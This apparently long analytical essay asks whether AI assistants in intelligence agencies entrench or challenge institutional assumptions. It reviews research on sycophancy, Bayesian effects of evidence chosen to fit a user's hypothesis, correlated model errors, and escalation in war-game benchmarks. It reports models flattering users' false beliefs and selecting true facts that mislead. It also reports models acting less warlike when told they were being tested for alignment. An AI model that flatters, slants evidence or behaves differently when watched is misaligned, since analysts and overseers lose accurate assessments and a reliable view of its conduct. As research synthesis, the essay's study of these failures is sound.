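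### Warnings from military and intelligence writers

Militaries are adopting AI systems that help officers choose targets and plan operations. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, argues that sycophancy in these systems aggravates officers' existing biases in the short term. In the long term, it leads the organisation to trust its systems too much, presumably because people think a system that keeps agreeing with them is right. A summary from the Asser Institute, the research centre where Kwik works, gives the example of an officer who hears that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing (*Digital yes-men*, 2025).

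Kwik presents these effects as theory, and the officer in the example gets an answer that suits a personal wish rather than a service's doctrine. But personal wishes and doctrine are hard to separate in a military hierarchy. An officer often wants a target to be clear because of a plan that superiors have already approved.

An article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, gave a similar warning on 9 June 2026. It called AI sycophancy a "severe threat", as Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The PLA Daily article argued that agreeable models could enclose users in "information cocoons" and validate choices they had already made, by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. It listed intelligence assessment, command and wargaming among the activities at risk. The article is a commentary, and the passages Liu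 reports describe no test or incident. But its concern with choices already made is closer to the problem of an agency's assumptions than Kwik's case of the officer.

People in the US intelligence profession also worry that AI assistants will make analysts' views converge. Generative models tend toward the most common interpretation of a problem, and they can offer it while an analyst is still deciding what the question is. If an assistant frames the loitering survey ships as a sabotage problem, the analyst may compare five kinds of sabotage and never consider that the ships are doing oceanography. The same model can influence every analyst in the agency this way every day, which no colleague could do. Junior analysts may also argue less with their mentors and so get less practice at disagreeing.

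However, the most common interpretation in a model's training text may differ from the agency's. A model trained on public writing might lean toward what journalists or academics think about the ships. Convergence reinforces the agency's view if that view is also popular, or if the agency supplies it through a prompt, an archive or further training.

### How training comes to reward agreement

The pessimists' view also assumes that models lean toward agreement, and the standard explanation is that developers train them on human ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. They had GPT-4 label the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs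 was consistently one of the best predictors. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, so they were not simply rewarding flattery.

Developers usually use such ratings to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly. When Sharma and colleagues pushed answers harder toward high scores from the preference model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

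In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this process makes the problem worse. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the correcting ones.

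A small bias among raters can grow large this way. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time and corrects it half the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55 per cent of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn comparisons into scores, the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^β. If β is 10, the odds rise from even to about 7.4 to 1, so the model agrees 88 per cent of the time.

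If the model had initially agreed only 1 per cent of the time because it had high confidence in the facts, the same training would raise that rate to just 7 per cent. Intelligence questions rarely allow such confidence, so they are probably more vulnerable to sycophancy than arithmetic.

Newer evidence weakens the claim about raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the answers were in three large sets of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6 percentage points in the first dataset, 8.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often widest where the user was right and agreement was therefore not a fault.

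Raters also differed in whether they preferred agreement. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators from five countries on a project about diverse values slightly disfavoured it. Who rates the answers, and what they think they are judging, seems to matter at least as much as any general human preference for agreement. An agency that collects its own ratings could therefore end up either encouraging or discouraging agreement.

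### From the analyst's question to the agency's archive

An agency's assumptions could reach an assistant's answers through six channels: the analyst's wording, the system prompt, retrieval, fine-tuning, staff ratings and the review of drafts. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these channels in other fields, but there seem to be no public measurements of any of them inside an intelligence agency.

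The effect of the analyst's wording is the best documented. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that a user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 27 per cent. Current models vary widely. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on questions about fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents to search. When the user began with a wrong hypothesis, correct answers fell by 43.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the study detected no reduction for three of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

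The models that failed did so in different ways. When given the wrong hypothesis, Luna was 55.5 points less likely to find any document that contradicted it. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 found such documents as often as it did without the hypothesis, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points. An agency that checked only whether its assistant had found the contrary reports would catch Luna's failure but miss Haiku's.

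An analyst's wording can matter even when it states no opinion. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, count leading questions and appeals to authority as cues if the model shifts toward them and its reasoning gets worse as a result. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) used two nearly identical requests, one to "determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger and one to "show that" they do. An analyst on a sabotage desk could easily type the second kind without noticing. Such wording conveys the agency's assumption only if the analyst shares it.

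The closest evidence on the system prompt's effect comes from finance. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models read 3,575 company filings and give each a neutral score for the evidence, from −1 (bad news for investors) to +1 (good news). The system prompt assigned the model a role, such as a short seller, who profits when a share price falls. The role should not have affected the neutral score, but the four roles with the strongest effects moved it by 0.20 on average, and by 0.02 to 0.40 depending on the model.

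Part of this effect arose because models in different roles retrieved different passages. But 69 per cent of it remained when Asaad and colleagues gave every role identical passages, so the models were also reading the same text differently. A prompt that describes an assistant's mission as detecting preparations for sabotage might likewise change how it reads a radio call about a winch, though this is an inference from another field. Asaad and colleagues also measured only whether scores changed, and had no independent standard for which scores were right.

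Mission statements could also affect preparatory work. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026) found that telling a model the purpose of a research project changed its outputs even when it was only preparing intermediate data and made no predictions. The equivalent in intelligence would be a model that scores incoming reports for relevance. If its instructions say the scores will be used in an assessment of sabotage, reports of broken winches may rank lower before any analyst has formed a view.

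Retrieval's role in reinforcing an agency's assumptions is partly documented. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) argues that the more faithfully a model follows the documents it retrieves, the more likely its answer is to reflect their balance of opinion. This is awkward for an agency, which wants an assistant to be faithful to its sources.

Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, tested whether models stay neutral when they answer questions using news articles. They used 1,907 questions, each paired with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. They broke the articles into single facts and marked those whose selection might sway a reader. Models reproduced slanted facts from all three kinds of article, but more from some than from others. Newer and larger models did no better. The slanted facts could all be true, so a check for false statements would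 not have found the problem.

These models received three competing accounts, but an agency's archive may contain only one, repeated in paper after paper, much as the President's Daily Brief repeatedly covered Iraq's weapons. The order of documents could also matter. Xiao and Yu found that nine of their ten models were more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 points, when the top search result supported that answer instead of the right one. An archive's search tool would put the old conclusion first if it ranked the agency's own estimates above raw reports.

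An agency's estimate also carries authority, which may sway a model. According to *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), changing an analyst's credentials reversed 22.6 per cent of models' decisions in finance, but almost none in criminal justice or education. Nobody knows whether intelligence analysis would resemble finance or the other two fields.

It is not publicly known whether agencies let assistants retrieve their finished assessments. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the US agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises and answers questions about unclassified material from public and commercial sources. Such a tool could pass on the slant of the news, but it could pass on the agency's slant only if someone connected it to the agency's own papers. The withdrawal of 19 CIA reports would then affect its answers too.

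### Fine-tuning, staff ratings and draft review

Fine-tuning a model on an agency's finished products could reinforce the agency's assumptions, though this is an inference. US rules permit agencies to fine-tune models, and the Asser Institute mentions that the Dutch army is developing its own version of ChatGPT, called DefGPT, but neither fact establishes what text anyone uses for training. The argument is that a model trained to continue old assessments would learn their conclusions along with their style. When a model retrieves old papers, a reviewer can inspect the list of what it retrieved. There is no such list for a conclusion learned in training, and the model might repeat that conclusion even without access to the archive.

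A reasonable objection is that good assessments set out alternatives, state assumptions and admit low confidence, so a model trained on them might pick up those habits as well. The result would depend on which papers the agency chose. A model trained on papers that mention the alternative in half a sentence would learn to do the same.

Staff ratings would act through the preference training described above. This mechanism is documented among ordinary raters, but its use inside agencies is only inferred. An agency might, for example, train its next assistant on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that analysts give each answer. Where analysts disagreed, their ratings would partly cancel out, but if nearly all of them shared an assumption, answers that contradicted it would keep getting lower ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters given different instructions rewarded agreement much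 less. This gives some reason for hope, since an agency could ask its staff to rate how well an answer treats the evidence instead of whether they like it.

The sixth channel, draft review, is among the CIA's announced plans for AI assistants. Ellis, the deputy director, did not suggest that assistants would enforce the agency's conclusions. But an assistant that checks whether a paper explains its departures from earlier judgements would flag drafts that change the agency's line and often find nothing to flag in drafts that repeat it. Analysts in a hurry would soon learn that repeating the line gets a draft through review faster. This could happen even if the model had no sycophantic tendency.

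The closest experiment tested automated grading during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 agreeable-sounding values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated grader favour sycophancy. They trained a small model under grading rules that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points, a modest effect. Among values chosen at random, some raised it and others lowered it. So a grading rule can train a model to agree inappropriately, but most of the harm depends on what someone writes in the rule.

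Buying several models might not solve this. Defense One reports that Ellis also said the CIA wants to use multiple vendors so that no single company can constrain its work. Different models may well have different faults, as Xiao and Yu's results suggest. But if they all search the same archive under the same mission statement, their agreement would be poor evidence that the agency is right.

### Evidence chosen to fit a hypothesis

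All these channels might slant any one answer only slightly. The argument that slight slants add up comes from probability theory and doesn't depend on analysts being lazy or biased. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that a perfectly rational person can become more certain of a hypothesis without getting closer to the truth. They also tested the idea on people who were trying to work out a number rule with a chatbot.

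Suppose a neighbour's army is gathering near the border, either to attack or to hold an exercise. Each report is threatening or benign. A report has a 0.8 probability of being threatening if an attack is coming and 0.4 if the army is holding an exercise, so its probability of being benign is 0.2 if an attack is coming and 0.6 if not. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The ratio for attack over exercise is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for a threatening report and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for a benign one. A rational analyst multiplies the odds of an attack by the ratio for each independent report.

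Now suppose it really is an exercise. The agency has 100 reports, 40 of them threatening and 60 benign, and the analyst starts from even odds. An assistant that picks five typical reports supplies two threatening and three benign. The odds of an attack become 2 × 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or a probability of about 13 per cent. An assistant that picks five in the proportions expected if an attack were coming supplies four threatening and one benign. The odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/3 = 16/3, or a probability of about 84 per cent. With ten reports in the same proportions, the probability would be about 97 per cent.

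Every report in the second selection is genuine, so a reviewer who checked each citation would find nothing wrong, and might even take the single benign report as a sign of balance.

Batista and Griffiths's derivation is more general. A user sees initial evidence, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability p(*h* | *d*₀). The user picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, in proportion to these probabilities and tells the assistant. An unbiased assistant ignores *h*\* and returns evidence as the world produces it. Over many rounds, the user comes to favour whichever hypothesis best predicts the real evidence.

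A sycophantic assistant instead draws its next item, *d*₁, from p(*d* | *h*\*), the evidence that one would expect if *h*\* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates by Bayes' rule in the normal way:

p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = p(*d*₁ | *h*) p(*h* | *d*₀) / Σ p(*d*₁ | *h*′) p(*h*′ | *d*₀)

Averaging the result across many such users means weighting each possible item by how often it will turn up, which is Σ p(*d*₁ | *h*\*) p(*h*\* | *d*₀). This is the same sum as the denominator, so the two cancel, and adding up over all possible items leaves p(*h* | *d*₀). The users' beliefs are therefore unchanged on average.

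In the border example, a group's average estimate can stay the same while its members move further apart. Suppose a group of analysts start at even odds, half of them suggest an attack and half an exercise, and each receives one report chosen to suit that suggestion. The first half move to 58 per cent for an attack on average, and the second half to 42, so the group's average is still 50. If the assistant keeps supplying evidence for each analyst's original suggestion, both halves become increasingly certain, though at most one half can be right.

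An agency's assumption would harm the group more. The cancellation works because the hypotheses come from the analysts' own mixed beliefs. If the prompt and the archive make the assistant choose evidence for an attack whatever the analyst suggests, both halves move toward an attack, and the average rises from 50 to 58 per cent after one report. Analysts would then arrive at a coordination meeting in agreement, each citing different genuine reports, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Batista and Griffiths do not discuss this case, but it follows from their setup.

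### Whether analysts would correct for the selection

The weak premise is that users do not know how the assistant chose the evidence. An analyst who knew that it always picked reports as if an attack were coming would learn nothing from four threatening reports out of five, because that mix would be just as likely if no attack were coming. The analyst should then keep the estimated chance of an attack at 50 per cent. Intelligence analysts are also more likely than most people to ask where a set of reports came from, and they know what their agency thinks, so they could guess which way the selection was slanted.

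However, an analyst may know that a slant is possible without knowing whether it is there. Suppose that the analyst thinks it equally likely that the assistant is unbiased and that it always selects for an attack. After the four threatening reports and one benign one, the rational estimate is 63 per cent. That is far better than 84 per cent, but the estimate has still moved in the wrong direction if the army is only exercising. More reports in the same proportions would never push the estimate above about 67 per cent, so suspicion limits the error without removing it.

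*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest reply to the objection. It simulated 100-round conversations between an ideally rational user and a chatbot that was sycophantic in only some of its answers, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of something false. In one version, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was, while also working out the truth. These users became falsely certain much less often, but still more often than users of an impartial chatbot.

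Restricting the chatbot to true statements did not solve the problem either. Users who knew about the sycophancy were misled more by a chatbot that selected true facts than by one that could make things up, probably because selection is harder to spot. When the chatbot could make things up, these informed users did worst at moderate levels of sycophancy. They noticed when a chatbot was blatantly sycophantic, but they trusted one that was informative half the time enough to be misled by it.

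An assistant's bias toward the agency's views might be even harder to detect, because it stays the same whatever the analyst types. The simulated users could notice that the chatbot's answers followed their own opinions.

In the simulation, awareness of sycophancy did not fully protect even a perfect reasoner, but this does not establish how often real analysts would go wrong. The simulated users learned about the world only from the chatbot, whereas analysts can call a naval specialist or open the full set of 100 reports and count. The pessimists' case is therefore strongest where such checks are impractical, as in the triage that the NSA wants to automate.

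## The view that AI assistants can correct an agency's assumptions

Optimists about AI assistants cite the same failures as pessimists, such as the 2002 estimate on Iraq. They argue that the agencies had too little time and too few people willing to object. A language model can produce objections cheaply at any hour, so an assistant might challenge an agency's assumptions far more often than its staff do.

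### What a machine critic could do

An AI assistant has no career to protect, so it lacks one reason analysts have to avoid writing an unwelcome paper. Lieutenant Siman-Tov's superior could block his warning in 1973, and an analyst today who contradicts the head of the desk may worry about the next posting. The assistant's advantage is real but smaller than it seems, because training can make a model agreeable even without career pressure, and the analyst who takes its objection into a meeting still faces that pressure.

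Models can also write alternative assessments quickly. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that testing a conclusion against competing hypotheses has always taken a lot of time and labour, and that AI tools can now do it "at scale". In the cable case, an analyst could ask for three complete drafts from the same reports, one arguing for sabotage, one for seabed science and one for a show of force that the rival wanted the satellites to see. A colleague might need days to write each one. If AI tools also kept the searchable log envisioned in another Cipher Brief article, a reader could see why the analyst had rejected the science explanation.

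The third attraction is that a model could reread twenty years of reports before every draft, which no analyst can do. Policymakers delegate to analysts, as Martin describes, and analysts could in turn delegate this reading to a model. For the 2002 estimate, a program that traced each claim back through the twelve earlier papers might have shown that almost everything about the mobile laboratories came from Curveball. However, because people delegate what they can't do themselves, they also find the results hard to check.

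Finally, an assistant could check every draft for missing alternatives, whereas agencies now evaluate only a selection of their papers against ICD 203. The CIA has publicly embraced this idea, and its planned AI coworkers would compare drafts against tradecraft standards. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* describes the agency as relying on AI to make analysis more rigorous as well as quicker. There seem to be no public figures showing whether analysis has become more rigorous.

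### The "Chief Skeptic"

Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, want to go further. In *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), they share the pessimists' worry that a compliant assistant will create an echo chamber in which human and machine biases reinforce each other. They therefore propose a "Chief Skeptic", a model designed primarily to raise doubts, and to disagree at the right time and in the right way.

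The Chief Skeptic would use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a technique from Heuer's work at the CIA. ACH scores each item of evidence against several hypotheses and favours the one with the least evidence against it. The model would also act as a "calibration governor", rejecting phrases such as "we feel strongly" and asking for a probability instead. For example, before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, it would have asked managers to calculate the chance of catastrophe from the temperature data on the rocket's seals.

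Woolley and McConnell write that such a model would have "systematically dismantled the case for WMD in Iraq" by making policymakers consider that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. This is too confident if Jervis is right that better analysis probably would not have reversed the estimate. ACH also depends on someone judging how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis. A model that relied on the CIA's papers for background might have accepted that the rocket explanation for the aluminium tubes was a cover story. It could then have scored the tubes' match with Iraq's declared rockets as consistent with both hypotheses, producing a table that looked rigorous but supported the wrong answer.

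The proposal calls the machine "incorruptible", but whoever writes its system prompt can change which assumptions it challenges. The proposal also describes no prototype or trial. It is useful as a clear statement of what optimists hope for, and the Iraq example shows that they have to assume the machine will not make the same mistakes as the agency.

### Why the critic's errors must be independent

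Suppose that an agency and a model each estimate how many ships a rival could use to cut cables. Call their errors *e*₁ and *e*₂. Both errors are zero on average and have the same variance, σ², which is the average squared size of the miss. Their correlation is *r*, so *r* is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If the analyst averages the two estimates, the error is (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2, and its variance is

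(σ² + σ² + 2*r*σ²) / 4 = σ² (1 + *r*) / 2

Averaging two estimates halves the error variance if their errors are unrelated, but reduces it by only 10 per cent if the errors correlate at *r* = 0.8. If each estimate typically misses by 10 ships, the average misses by about 7 in the first case and about 9.5 in the second.

Adding more models hardly helps when errors are highly correlated. With *n* assessors, the share of the variance that remains is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which approaches *r* as *n* grows. At a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand models would leave about 80 per cent of the variance. The formula also covers only random error. If the agency and the model both overestimate by ten ships on average, their combined estimate will too.

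A model could easily pick up an agency's errors from old assessments it retrieves. It could also learn them from public text in its training data, because agencies and officials influence what the public reads. A model trained on the news coverage of 2002 would have learned the claims about Iraq's tubes and laboratories but not the classified dissents.

### How often models make the same mistakes

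There seems to be no public study of how closely a model's errors match an intelligence agency's. The nearest evidence compares models with each other and with human forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events on Metaculus, a forecasting site, whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula above, averaging all three models therefore leaves about 85 per cent of one model's error variance. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between two human forecasters' errors.

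The method probably exaggerates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro measures error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 0 or 1. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, two excellent forecasters will both say 70 per cent, and both will miss by 70 points if it doesn't happen. That counts as a shared error, although neither made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects the unpredictability of events, and the human range may not be directly comparable. The models are also old, and they gave only a number, without searching for information or giving reasons.

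Spiro's more worrying finding for intelligence is that all three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If that carried over to questions such as whether a neighbour will attack, a panel of models would all overestimate the threat. Across five subjects, the models' pattern of error also had a correlation of 0.87 with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. Both groups overestimated most on technology. This suggests that models learned human biases from human writing, but five subjects are very few, and the resemblance disappeared in questions settled later.

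Tests with known answers avoid the problem of unpredictable events. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models. When several got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture share more errors, and so do more accurate models. So even if more capable models resist pressure better, they may be less useful as checks on one another.

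These results suggest that the CIA's plan to buy from several vendors offers less protection than its number of contracts might lead one to expect. They bear less on the optimists' main premise, because two models can share mistakes that the agency doesn't make, and so even very similar models can still notice what the agency's analysts have missed.

### Whether models lean toward escalation or restraint

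A model could also make the same errors as an agency without deferring to it, if both tended to overestimate threats. Researchers have looked for this tendency by putting models in imaginary international crises. This evidence is indirect, because researchers mostly ask the models what a state should do, while an intelligence assessment is about what is happening, and a model might advise restraint yet still overestimate a threat.

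The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI built the first large benchmark of this kind. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 scenarios written by specialists, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Swapping different countries into them produced 66,473 questions. In one, a state that resents an old border treaty must either accept it or send troops into the disputed area. For each question, the model picks from two or three such responses.

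On one kind of question, Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models chose escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they were not generally hawkish, since all seven models chose cooperation more than 75 per cent of the time when advising any of five major powers.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the same group (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on nuclear policy. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country and wording, and asked every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose actual use in less than 2 per cent of answers. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. An analyst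 can average out this random variation by asking repeatedly, but repetition does not remove a steady lean.

War games that last many turns have produced more violence. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could announce one thing while doing another. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. The 95% figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to alerts and threats,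 not nuclear strikes.

GPT-5.2 appears in three of these experiments, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters:

- In the nuclear benchmark, it chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of crisis answers.
- In Payne's games, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline, but in every game with one.
- Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave it a board game in which a nuclear strike on a defenceless opponent guaranteed victory, and it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs.

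Calling this model a hawk or a dove makes little sense. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticises commentators for reading such games as proof either that AI in military systems will cause escalation or that it will revolutionise wargaming, when the games provide data about language models.

The newest models studied look fairly restrained when asked a plain question. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale war. The scenarios covered every combination of high and low chances of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7. For 17 of the 20 models, the chance of success mattered most.

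| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B |
| Payne, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B |
| Touchent, August 2026 | GPT-5.2, three Claude models (4.5 and 4.6), two Gemini models (3 and 3.1), Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 |
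| Chupilkin, September 2026 | 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro |

The models in the 2025 benchmark are long out of date, and all five studies came out too early to cover models released since September. The two benchmarks also include no human answers, so they can rank models against each other but can't show whether any of them is more warlike than a general or a diplomat.

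### Mistaking a lean for deference

When an agency expects sabotage and its assistant judges the survey ships a sabotage risk, the assistant may be telling the agency what it wants to hear, or it may give the same answer to anybody. To find out, a tester could keep the reports fixed and run the question three times, with instructions from an agency that expects sabotage, with neutral instructions, and with instructions from an agency that expects scientific research. Sabotage probabilities of 72, 70 and 69 per cent would suggest that the model leans that way on its own, while 72, 50 and 28 per cent would suggest deference. Rewriting the instructions would help with deference but do almost nothing about the model's own lean.

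The 2025 benchmark shows how the confusion could arise. Three models advised the United States and Britain to use force in more than half of the two-choice crisis scenarios, and no model did so for China, India or Russia. The researchers gave the models no agency's view to agree with, but an American agency using one of those three might still suspect it of flattering Washington's hawks. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes the difference to training data, though the study did not test that explanation. The pattern also may not last. In the 2026 benchmark, models chose nuclear options least often on average when advising the United States, though that is a narrower question than whether to use force.

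Optimists may also mistake a model's general caution for a willingness to challenge an alarmist agency. If the model classifies most ships as "probably research," its disagreement with the agency provides little information about these particular ships.

Models' leanings are also easy to shift, which further blurs the distinction. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, all 20 became less willing to start a war, and the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3. In nine models, civilian deaths overtook the chance of success as a consideration behind the ratings. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a version of the game where it was already winning, launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent's prompt also told the models that their leadership expected them to win, so a high launch rate might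 reflect the models following that sentence more than any tendency to choose war.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, treat this flexibility as good news. In an earlier war game, five older models had all tended to escalate. Elbaum and Panter reran it with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before each move cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, and asking it to think about balancing its objectives against the risk of an unwanted reaction cut the score by 28 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result supports the optimists' claim that users can correct a model's bias with little effort, at least in one small model. But an agency could presumably write an instruction that pushes the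 model toward alarm just as easily, and a model that follows instructions this closely is not a very independent critic of whoever writes them.

CSIS's own advice creates a similar difficulty. CSIS sensibly advises agencies to test models for bias before using them, but it also advises tailoring them to specific strategic needs. Tailoring could remove a crude bias toward force learned from public text, but it could also replace that bias with the agency's own assumptions, which would raise the correlation that the optimists need to keep low.

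### What a partly independent critic is worth

Optimists can accept most of this and reply that a partly independent critic may still be better than none. Even when the errors in two opinions have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them removes a tenth of the error variance, and the second opinion takes little time or money to get. More importantly, a critic's job is to raise possibilities for an analyst to check, rather than to supply an opinion for averaging. In the Colombian legal test, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, even though the majority vote did badly. An intelligence analyst reading such a set of answers would still have to recognise the right one without an answer key.

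Some of the work also needs little independence from the agency's view. Tracing five reports back to one defector is mostly record-keeping, and a model could do it well even if it treated the defector's claims as true. Noticing that a draft never mentions seabed science needs somewhat more independence. Judging whether sabotage is likely needs the most, so the optimists' case is weakest for the draft key judgements that the CIA wants its assistants to help write.

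The main danger is false reassurance. Suppose one draft in five reaches the wrong conclusion, and a good independent critic would object to 70 per cent of the wrong drafts and 20 per cent of the right ones. If the critic doesn't object to a draft, the chance that the draft is wrong falls from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent. Suppose instead that the critic shares many of the agency's assumptions and objects to only 30 per cent of the wrong drafts. The lack of an objection still lowers the chance of error, but only to about 18 per cent. A manager who believes this critic is independent will think the risk is half what it is, and may skip the outside review that would have found the mistake.

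An agency can make an AI critic more independent by giving it only the underlying reports and withholding the agency's old assessments and mission statement. The model would still be influenced by its training, and the reports would still reflect earlier decisions about what to collect. The model would also lack background that is often correct. Someone would then have to take its objections seriously. Objections alone have not been enough in the past. Israel had a devil's advocate unit in 2023, and the State Department put its dissent on Iraq in writing in 2002.

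## The view that relying on an agency's assessment is often justified

An agency often knows things that its assistant doesn't, so an assistant that leans toward the agency's assessment may simply be using good information. Pessimists and optimists, by contrast, both treat an agency's view mainly as a possible source of error. The hard part is telling justified reliance apart from sycophancy. Philosophers and psychologists have studied when people should defer to others and how prior beliefs should affect how they interpret new evidence. Hardly any of that work concerns intelligence, so applying it to agencies is an inference.

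### Why an agency's view counts as evidence

Suppose a neighbour's army is gathering near the border again, and the agency's latest paper puts the chance of an attack at 70 per cent. Unlike the assistant, the agency may have based its estimate partly on a source in the neighbour's defence ministry whose reports only a dozen people can read, and on twenty years of watching the same army hold exercises.

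The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues in *Experts* (2001) that people who cannot see or follow an expert's reasons may still have good grounds for believing that the expert's reasons are good. For an agency, the best grounds would be its forecasting record. If about seven in ten of the events it rated 70 per cent likely happened, 70 per cent is a sensible starting estimate for an AI assistant the next time the agency gives that figure. If only four in ten did, the assistant should start nearer 40. Attacks are rare, so the agency would have to check its record on many forecasts of smaller events.

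Ignoring an agency's assessment can make an assistant's estimate less accurate. Suppose a new report is twice as likely to appear if no attack is coming as if one is. An assistant that started from even odds would put the chance of an attack at 33 per cent, while one that started from the agency's figure of 70 per cent would put it at 54 per cent. If the agency's figure is sound, the estimate that seems more independent is 21 points too low.

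Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), who measure sycophancy in *Pander Score*, similarly point out that a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic. Their score measures how far a model's answer moves with the user's apparent opinion when the prompt contains no new evidence, and zero means the answer doesn't move. An agency's estimate often does provide new evidence, so an assistant shouldn't aim for zero when responding to one.

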